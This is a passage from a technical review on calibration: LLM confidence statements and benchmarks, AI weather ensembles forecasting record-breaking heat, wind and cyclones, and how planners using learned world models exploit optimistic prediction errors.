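Training for correctness alone increased calibration error on every test, though only slightly for the smaller model on maths. The larger model had an ECE of 0.942 on SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of the questions correctly, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. CALIBER reduced calibration error on every test and was only one or two points less accurate on maths than training for correctness alone. Whether post-training damages calibration therefore depends on what it rewards.

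Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions. ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. They saw the same pattern in two image networks, much as Guo and colleagues had in 2017. To counter this, they save the early model and penalise the later one if its predictions differ too much from the early model's.

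### Frontier models in 2026

Whether frontier models are overconfident depends on the model and how hard the questions are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that were written for the benchmark and kept private. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

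Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing randomly among four options with a stated confidence of 25%.

That benchmark is harsher than it looks because the Brier score depends on more than calibration. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, even though it would be perfectly calibrated and more useful than a guesser. But a calibrated model can't average worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a score of 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated.

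In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%, but mostly underconfident on science and reading questions, where they were more accurate. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence, as it does when image classifiers process blurred photographs.

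Newer models can still be overconfident on practical tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each, giving them either only the relevant documents or the same documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 95% of the time, which matched its average confidence on those answers. But when it stated between 80% and 89%, it was right only 65% of the time.

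Calibration got worse for both models when they had to search. Sánchez's figures for four bands of confidence imply that ECE rose from about 0.05 to 0.10 for Fable 5 and from 0.16 to 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough estimates from few questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models were probably somewhat less overconfident than the figures suggest.

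Overconfidence was far greater on problems that nobody had solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were unclear or already settled, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs.

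| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The forecasts were useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The request may have caused some of the overconfidence. If a model can't find 100 open problems it has an even chance of solving, it has to overstate its chances to complete such a list.

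### Facts seen once in training

Some questions are hard because the answer appeared only once in the training data, or never. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that a calibrated model is bound to make false statements about such facts. By "calibrated" they mean a property of the statements a model writes, not of its confidence in them. They group all possible statements by how likely the model is to write them, and call the model calibrated if its total probability for each group matches how often the source of the training data produces statements in that group.

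Suppose the training data contain 10,000 sentences that each give someone's birthday, and 2,000 of these are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Under a statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this 20% share estimates the chance that the next sentence from the same source will state a birthday missing from the data. The training sentences therefore cover only about 80% of what the source produces, and a calibrated model has to give the other 20% of its probability to new sentences. The data don't show when the people in those sentences were born, so the model can only spread that 20% evenly over 365 possible birthdays for each person, of which one is right. About 19.9% of the birthday sentences it writes will be false.

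The general result has the form

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

It applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. A model can do better on facts that follow a pattern or that it can look up.

A language model doesn't have to assert an answer. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, the model can say that it doesn't know, or name a date and give it a 0.3% chance of being right. The second answer is calibrated in the ordinary sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) says that errors are not inevitable for a model that can abstain. It attributes the persistence of false answers partly to tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average,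 while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

There is evidence that models can recognise when they lack a fact. On the nearly unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, the better models gave about 25% confidence, which is the right figure for a guess made with no information. They were too cautious, because their guesses were correct far more than a quarter of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Finlay and colleagues' larger model was nearly certain of its answers on SimpleQA. That model would have been better calibrated if it had given the same answers with 5% confidence.

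### Other subjects and languages

A model may be well calibrated on one subject only because of how hard that subject happens to be. Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with a simpler method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. With the larger model, the simpler method had an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost equal to CALIBER's 0.022. But its ECEs on all four tests are what a model would get by stating about 80% confidence every time. That gives a low ECE on maths, where the model was right 83% of the time, but on SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time, the ECE was 0.756.

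Two models can both distinguish easy maths problems from hard ones but differ in calibration on other subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets for CALIBER's two confidence statements, the smaller model's ECE on maths was 0.024, slightly better than with the intended targets, but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529. CALIBER's own results also varied widely by subject. The larger model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA but 0.399 on SimpleQA. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA, it stated about 45% confidence there on average.

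Zollo and colleagues tried to get the benefits of agreement without asking every question 100 times. Their method, BASC, has the model answer each question in an initial set twice and records whether the two answers agree. It doesn't need the correct answers. If 100 first answers have a token probability of about 0.9, and the second answer agrees with 70 of them, BASC converts a token probability of 0.9 into a confidence of 70%. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. A second version replaces the token probability with a score learned from the model's internal activity.

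They tested both versions on questions from the dataset used to fit them and on questions from a different one. The maths tests used two datasets, and the factual tests used three. For the language tests, they used maths problems in eight languages, fitting the method on one group of languages and testing it on another. The table gives the average ECE.

| Measure | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Factual, same dataset | Factual, other dataset | Maths, other languages |
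|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Stated percentage | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| BASC, token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| BASC, learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

On a different maths dataset, BASC's error doubled with the learned score and tripled with token probabilities, making the token-probability version worse than no correction. BASC still helped across languages and on factual questions. Agreement among 100 answers did not get worse, because researchers measure it afresh for each question and fit nothing beforehand. Its error was much higher on factual questions than on maths, perhaps because a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it. Zollo and colleagues did not test a correction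 fitted to maths on factual questions, which would be a bigger change than any in the table.

Corrections fitted on labelled answers can also fail to transfer to new tasks. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that act as judges by estimating the probability that another model's answer is correct, on eight kinds of task including maths, summaries and code. For eight small judges and every ordered pair of tasks, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from the other. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of these 448 transfers, and temperature scaling in 13%. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task made it worse in 9%.

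Platt scaling probably did more harm because it adds a constant as well as rescaling, and the constant can reflect how often answers to the old task were right. In a fifth of the fits, it gave nearly the same probability to every answer. It also did more harm to better judges. Among four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. The one frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised that score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by the same amount.

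Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, suggest that some models may have no single temperature that works for every subject. They propose instead fine-tuning the model with training loss settings chosen to make its predictions less concentrated.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new subject without labelled answers from it or an assumption about how it resembles the old one. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks that look identical, even in the judge's scores. Answers are right 25% of the time in one task and 75% in the other, so any probability the method gives will be at least 25 points off in one of them. This limit also applies to BASC, whose guarantee covers how often answers agree rather than whether they are right.

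### Coverage when only the settings change

A language model's probabilities can change even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. They or their users can also change the sampling temperature, which alters probabilities in the same way as temperature scaling but is usually done to make the text more or less varied.

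Such changes can break the guarantee of conformal prediction, which assumes that new cases come from the same process as the calibration cases. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and that calibration set a rule of listing every answer with at least 15%, so all three are listed. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 82%, 9% and 9%, so the list contains only the first answer and misses the right one if it was either of the other two.

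Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how coverage changes when a model runs at a different temperature or precision from the one used for calibration. They tested eight small models at 12 combinations of four temperatures and three levels of precision. With a coverage target of 90%, they ran the models at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used other settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst settings for each model. Nine of the 11 other combinations had a different temperature, so temperature may account for most of the drop.

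The effect was weaker on other tasks. With mismatched settings, average coverage was 82.7% on a test of common sense, 86.3% on a task of sorting encyclopedia entries, and within a few points of the target on a task of choosing actions for a phone. Some models still had more than 90% coverage on the encyclopedia task. Using the most cautious threshold from all 12 combinations brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case, but it made the lists longer, and it protects only against settings that the engineers included.

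### Simulating outcomes and writing world models

A language model could serve as a world model by predicting what will happen after an action. LifeEval, Michael and colleagues' test, comes close to measuring this ability because it compares a model's probabilities for a future event with known rates. The model receives a person's sex and current age and predicts the age at which the person will die. It also estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US life tables provide the true probabilities.

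Averaged over all the questions, the guesses of ten of the 11 models had a 53% to 55% chance of being close enough, and the best possible guesses would have had a 57% chance. But the models differed greatly in the probabilities they stated. The five reasoning models gave their guesses an average chance of 53.5% and had a mean ECE of 0.037, while the other six gave theirs 66.5% and had a mean ECE of 0.150. On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of only one year, the 11 models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. A model may therefore predict the most likely outcome well but still state poor probabilities. Lifespans are an easy case, since life tables are public and a model may have learned them, whereas no such table exists for a new machine.

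Errors in single predictions can compound over a plan. Suppose a model gives each of ten steps a 98% chance of success when the true chance is 82%, roughly the gap that Sánchez found for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole plan has a 14% chance of working, but the model's estimates imply an 82% chance.

Running a simulation many times and counting the accidents does not avoid the problem, because the count depends on the sampling temperature. For example, a single token might decide between "accident" and "no accident". If the model gives "accident" a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 to get tidier text cuts that chance to 0.01%, which makes accidents look a hundred times rarer.

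A language model can instead write a world model as a program or a list of rules, which people can read and test. The program then runs the same way whatever the language model's settings. The results on open conjectures suggest that the language model should propose and rank hazards, while engineers estimate their probabilities from data. But the structure the language model proposes also needs checking. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez prepare his paper, it produced accurate tables of his results but made false claims about how the study worked. That is a single case, but a world model could fail in the same way, with correct numbers attached to the wrong causes. A program that omits a hazard gives it a probability of zero, and asking for ten more programs won't reveal the omission if they all leave out the same hazard.

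## AI weather models on record-breaking extremes

AI weather models are learned world models whose predictions meteorologists can check against the real weather every day. A network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and feeds each prediction back in as input until it reaches the day of interest. It is simpler than a robot's world model because it doesn't have to account for actions, but it offers an unusually good test of whether a network's probabilities stay reliable in conditions more extreme than those it learned from.

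Most of these networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply on a record-breaking day. A network learns only from past examples, so there is good reason to doubt its forecasts of weather outside their range.

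### Checking an ensemble

Small errors in today's measurements grow into large forecast errors within days. Forecasters therefore run a physics model many times from slightly different starting points, and some AI models also add randomness inside the network. The resulting forecasts form an ensemble. If 10 of 50 forecasts in the ensemble exceed 40 °C, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of that happening.

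The spread-skill ratio divides the standard deviation of the ensemble members, which measures how much they disagree, by the typical error of their average. A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of 1. If the members typically lie 1 °C from their average, but that average typically misses the true temperature by 1.5 °C, the ratio is 0.67 and the ensemble is overconfident.

The occurrence ratio tests the forecast probability of one kind of event, such as a heat record, by dividing the number of events observed by the number the forecasts implied. A thousand forecasts that each give a 2% chance of a record imply 20 records. If 30 occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the model has underestimated the chance of a record. The calculation includes every forecast, whether or not a record followed, so it does not select cases by outcome.

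*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard called tail calibration, which requires an occurrence ratio of 1 and correct probabilities for how far a record will be exceeded. For example, if a model gives a 10% chance that a new record, if set, will be at least 2 °C higher than the old one, then one in ten of the records that follow such forecasts should be. This second test uses only cases where a record fell, but it is fair because it checks the model's probabilities conditional on a record falling.

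To rank models on extremes, researchers use a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores for exceeding every possible temperature. The weighted version counts only temperatures above a threshold t, such as the old record:

weighted CRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − H(z))² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and H(z) is 1 if the observed temperature was at most z and 0 if it was higher. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave a high chance of a record is penalised if none occurs. The score remains a proper scoring rule because the threshold is fixed before anyone knows the outcome.

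### Large errors on broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that each make a single forecast instead of an ensemble. They used the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records for each calendar month at each grid point on land outside Antarctica. They found 162,751 cases in 2020 that broke the records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many grid points.

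The baseline for the AI models was HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models were better on wind. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

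Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected AI ensembles trained on the same data to have it too. Judging forecasts only on observed extremes can mislead, so they ran other checks. In one, HRES still did better than GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not a record followed.

### Why a good average looks too low

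Two replies appeared in October 2026, one by Wessel and colleagues and the other, *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both papers point out that the three AI models were trained to minimise squared or similar errors, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. This average is rarely extreme, and it will look too low on any days selected because they turned out hot.

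For example, suppose that on a certain kind of summer day the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and the old record is 41 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 40 °C every time. Over 100 such days, about 40 will break the record, but the forecast will never predict one. The record days will average 43 °C, so the forecast will be 3 °C too low on them, and it will be 4 °C too low on the 20 or so days that reach 44 °C. Even this perfect forecast of the average predicts too few records, predicts temperatures that are too low, and has errors that grow with the margin, which are the three failures that Zhang and colleagues found. An ensemble with the same information would correctly give a 40% chance of a record.

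This explains why the AI models looked bad, but not why HRES looked better. If HRES were a single simulation that picked one of the five temperatures at random, its forecasts would also average 40 °C on the record days, which is 3 °C too low. Its typical error would be larger than that of the average forecast (4.2 °C versus 3.2 °C). So HRES must have had some other advantage.

One possible advantage of HRES is that it predicts extremes more often. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of the original study, counted HRES's hits and false alarms for 2022. The table gives the results per 100 heat records that occurred, pooled over lead times of one to ten days. Aurora is another AI model that makes single forecasts.

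| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES does well on a test restricted to observed records because the test counts misses and ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a weighted squared error that covers all cases, and HRES did worse than every AI model at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When they used hindsight to correct each model's forecasts, all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less. The rankings differed mainly because the models were miscalibrated in opposite directions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models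 for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a similar correction and found that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings.

The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. Measurements aren't available at every grid point, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate of the weather. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and checked most AI models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts its own forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and used the same reference for every model. On heat records two days ahead, GraphCast had a typical error of 1.42 °C and HRES 2.27 °C when measured against ERA5. Measured against the operational analysis, the errors on the same cases were 1.40 °C and 0.87 °C, which reverses the ranking. The ranking also reversed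 on cases where both models had forecast a record, so the check that Zhang and colleagues used does not settle which model forecasts record heat better.

For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records whichever reference was used. The evidence that single AI forecasts are too weak is therefore more robust for extreme wind than for extreme heat, although selecting the cases by outcome still affects it.

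### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They compared two from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble, using 2022 temperature forecasts up to five days ahead at about 350,000 land grid points. They defined records separately for each place, month and time of day, again using ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and checked the forecasts against the operational analysis.

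They also tested the physics ensemble after post-hoc recalibration. The recalibration fits a bell curve for each place and lead time, based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Result for heat records | Physics | Corrected physics | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
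| Improvement in Brier score over physics, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The physics ensemble was the overconfident one here. There were 148 heat records for every 100 that its probabilities implied. Its spread-skill ratio was 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 at five days. The AI ensembles were close to calibrated in the tails, including for how far records were exceeded.

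The corrected physics ensemble had the best spread-skill ratio, but it overestimated the number of records by more than a third. Wessel and colleagues suggest that its bell curve gave too much probability to extreme heat. A correction that works on ordinary weather can therefore fail on extremes, as temperature scaling fitted to clear photographs can fail in fog.

The share of records above every member is harder to interpret, because it includes only cases where a record occurred. Suppose a perfect 50-member ensemble gives a record a 1% chance. In about 60% of such cases, no member will reach the old record, so any new record will lie above every member. The corrected ensemble overestimated the number of records, which also helps explain why it did so well on this measure. The large gap between the physics and AI ensembles is still informative, because the AI ensembles did not get their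 lower figures by greatly overestimating the number of records.

The temperature in London broke the local record on 19 July 2022. No member of the physics ensemble reached that temperature in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The AI ensembles did not always do better, as their early forecasts for Brussels on the same day were too hot.

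### How far the heat result reaches

A global occurrence ratio near 1 shows only marginal calibration, so regional errors could still cancel out. Wessel and colleagues compared regions mainly by Brier score, which depends on sharpness as well as calibration. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble in every region, but WeatherGen improved the Brier score for records by only 1–2% in Australia and the southern region outside the tropics, compared with 9–12% for WeatherNext 2.

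The calibration of the AI ensembles also depended on which dataset was used as the reference. Both ensembles had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis. In 2022, that analysis contained 795,818 cases of record heat on land and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the spread-skill ratios of both AI ensembles fell to about the level of the physics ensemble. With that reference, the physics ensemble also had the better Brier score for records at three days ahead.

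Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both references use station measurements. At 5,778 stations, the AI ensembles again did better than the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The AI models therefore do have an advantage, but their calibration against a gridded estimate may not hold for the temperature at a particular place.

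All of these figures cover temperature in a single year. Neighbouring points often broke records in the same heatwave, so the hundreds of thousands of cases provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. A year with different heatwaves could give a different ratio.

### Deeper records, stronger winds and longer forecasts

A model needs little extrapolation to predict a record that barely breaks the old one. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured how far each new record in 2022 exceeded the previous record, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme at that place. They tested WeatherNext 2, two other AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast), and GenCast-mini, a small relative of WeatherGen. They used ERA5 as the main reference and its records from 1979 to 2021 as the baseline.

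For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the weighted CRPS over the physics ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvements were 2–10% at the record and 26–46% at two units beyond it. The pattern of larger improvements farther beyond the record mostly persisted when the researchers used the operational analysis instead, but three of the four AI ensembles then generally did worse than the physics ensemble near the old record.

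Much of this advantage came from the physics ensemble's false alarms. Two days ahead, the ensemble predicted heat two units beyond the record 8.3 times as often as such heat occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of this excess may come from a mismatch between the physics model's climate and the ERA5 climate that defined the thresholds. Wessel and colleagues found that the ensemble predicted too few records, but they used a different reference and did not isolate records broken by such a wide margin.

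The AI ensembles' probabilities were also inaccurate at that depth. ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 predicted about two thirds as many cases as occurred, and the other two predicted more than twice as many. Only 28 cases went that far, and some may have come from the same heatwave. On these cases alone, the ordinary CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than that of the physics ensemble. This comparison includes only cases where the extreme occurred, so it favours a model that predicts too many extremes. Still, the 28 cases do not show that WeatherNext 2 is especially good at foreseeing such heat. Its overall score was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

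Cold records give better evidence of skill on the events themselves. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had lower weighted errors than the physics ensemble on the 203 cases that occurred two units beyond the old record. WeatherNext 2's weighted error averaged 0.38 °C, about half the physics ensemble's 0.74 °C.

For wind at the old record, three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble at every lead time tested. The fourth, GenCast-mini, did worse than the physics ensemble at every lead time, with a weighted CRPS 29% higher at two days. For winds two units beyond the record at ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also scored about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, while ArchesWeatherGen still beat it. WeatherNext 2 predicted these winds 5.3 times as often as they occurred. A verifier that relied on its probabilities would have overestimated the danger, but a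 model can also underestimate it.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

A local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a network's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a harder test by controlling the training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, this excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms.

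They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The full and control versions predicted the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. In forecasts from the version trained without strong tropical cyclones, the storms typically stopped strengthening soon after they passed the 988 hPa limit. When this version started from a storm that was already stronger than any it had trained on, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

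Selection by outcome can't explain this difference, because the researchers tested every version on the same storms. The smaller training set can't explain it either, because the control version's training set was just as small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the comparison with HRES is.

The spread of the forecasts also gave no warning of this failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers trained the network five times from different starting weights and ran each copy from 51 sets of initial conditions. None of the 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms fell below 980 hPa within five days, although the real storm fell below 970 hPa. Estimating the chance of a Category 5 storm by counting these forecasts would have given a figure near zero. The forecasts all missed the low pressure because the five copies had the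 same gap in their training data.

The network did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Versions trained without strong storms from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, could often predict Category 5 storms there, though less well than the version trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Many in the training data had equally low pressure, but they get their energy differently and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network can generalise from events with similar dynamics, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

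FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, and nobody has yet published the same experiment on an AI ensemble such as WeatherNext 2. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer ensembles on 178 cyclones without removing anything from the models' training data. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the true location a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. However, the strongest winds it forecast were still too weak, and its ensemble spread was miscalibrated. They tested only cyclones that formed, so their results do not show whether FGN gives the right probability that a cyclone will form.

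Some of the weakness comes from the training data. According to *TCBench* (2026), ERA5 underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, so a model could be perfectly calibrated against ERA5 and still underestimate the real danger. Engineers can correct the error if it is consistent. In *AIFS-TC* (2026), Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues added a simple correction to one of ECMWF's AI models, and its forecasts of cyclone strength became competitive with the best operational ones. But learning the correction requires records of real storms.

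### Why record heat went well

The AI ensembles probably do well on heat in large part because of how they were trained. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimise the CRPS, a proper scoring rule that covers all possible temperatures. WeatherGen was trained to generate samples from the distribution of possible weather. Both methods favour networks that represent rare outcomes, which a forecast of the average smooths away. Other fields can use these methods if they have enough data.

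The data are harder to reproduce in other fields. ERA5 covers decades of weather across the whole planet, and the same physics applies everywhere. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid, so a network can learn about London's future records from other places. This would fit with the cyclone experiment, where training on strong storms in one ocean helped the network forecast those in another. For a new kind of power station or a robot in an unfamiliar building, there may be no comparable data from elsewhere.

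Weather models also get frequent corrections. Each forecast starts from a fresh estimate of the atmosphere based on new observations, so errors have only a few days to grow, and the AI advantage did shrink at longer lead times. Outcomes can be checked within days at thousands of places. With a model of rare industrial accidents, it might take years to observe one outcome, which is too slow to detect an occurrence ratio of 1.5. Finally, a forecast doesn't affect the weather, whereas a robot's choices change the situations its world model has to predict.

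## Learned world models in robot planning and control

A robot acts on its world model's predictions, so the model's errors affect which situations the robot encounters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use such a model. A planner can use it to compare possible actions, a controller can learn from experience simulated by the model, and engineers can use the model to test a controller before running it on a robot.

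### Rolling a model forward

Most of these models compress camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state. A dynamics network takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. A video model also turns the predicted states back into images.

A planner uses the model to predict what would follow from many candidate sequences of actions, scores each prediction and keeps the sequence with the best score. The planner in Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) looks 32 steps ahead, carries out 16 actions and then plans again from a new image.

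Errors compound during a rollout. Suppose each prediction adds 1 cm of error to a robot's position, and any existing error grows by 10% per step, as it might if the robot were already heading slightly the wrong way. After k steps the error in centimetres is

(1.1^k − 1) / 0.1,

which is 16 cm after 10 steps and more than 11 metres after 50. If existing errors did not grow, the total after 50 steps would be 50 cm.

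Rolling a world model forward also shifts its inputs. The model learned from states in real recordings, but after the first step it receives its own predictions, which may not resemble any recorded state. A model can therefore be well calibrated one step ahead but badly overconfident 50 steps ahead.

### How a planner finds the model's errors

Planning causes another shift, because a planner selects actions for which the model predicts good outcomes. Suppose a robot can carry hot soup across a kitchen by four routes, and engineers have a log of 1,000 trips.

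| Route | Logged trips | Predicted risk of a spill | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly round the table | 500 | 3% | 3% |
| Quickly round the table | 430 | 4% | 4% |
| Between the chairs | 50 | 7% | 5% |
| Across the wet floor | 20 | 1% | 6% |

Over the log, the predicted and true risks both average 3.59%, and the ECE is only 0.002. But a planner that minimizes predicted risk will choose the wet floor, which is actually the most dangerous of the four routes. If the robot always goes that way, it will spill the soup on 6% of trips, and the ECE on those trips will be 0.05, 25 times its value on the log. The overestimate for the chairs no longer offsets the underestimate for the wet floor, because the robot never goes between the chairs.

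Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 5%, and the model's predictions are independent and normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest prediction will average about 3.8% among five plans, 2.5% among 100 and 1.8% among 1,000, but the chosen plan's true risk will still be 5%.

### Recalibrating on the robot's own plans

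Optimistic errors would do no harm if the model were calibrated on the plans the planner chooses. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at this. The agent acts on plans from its current model and adds the results to its data. It then retrains the model on one part of the data, recalibrates it on another, and repeats. If the soup robot did this, its trips across the wet floor would soon correct the 1% prediction.

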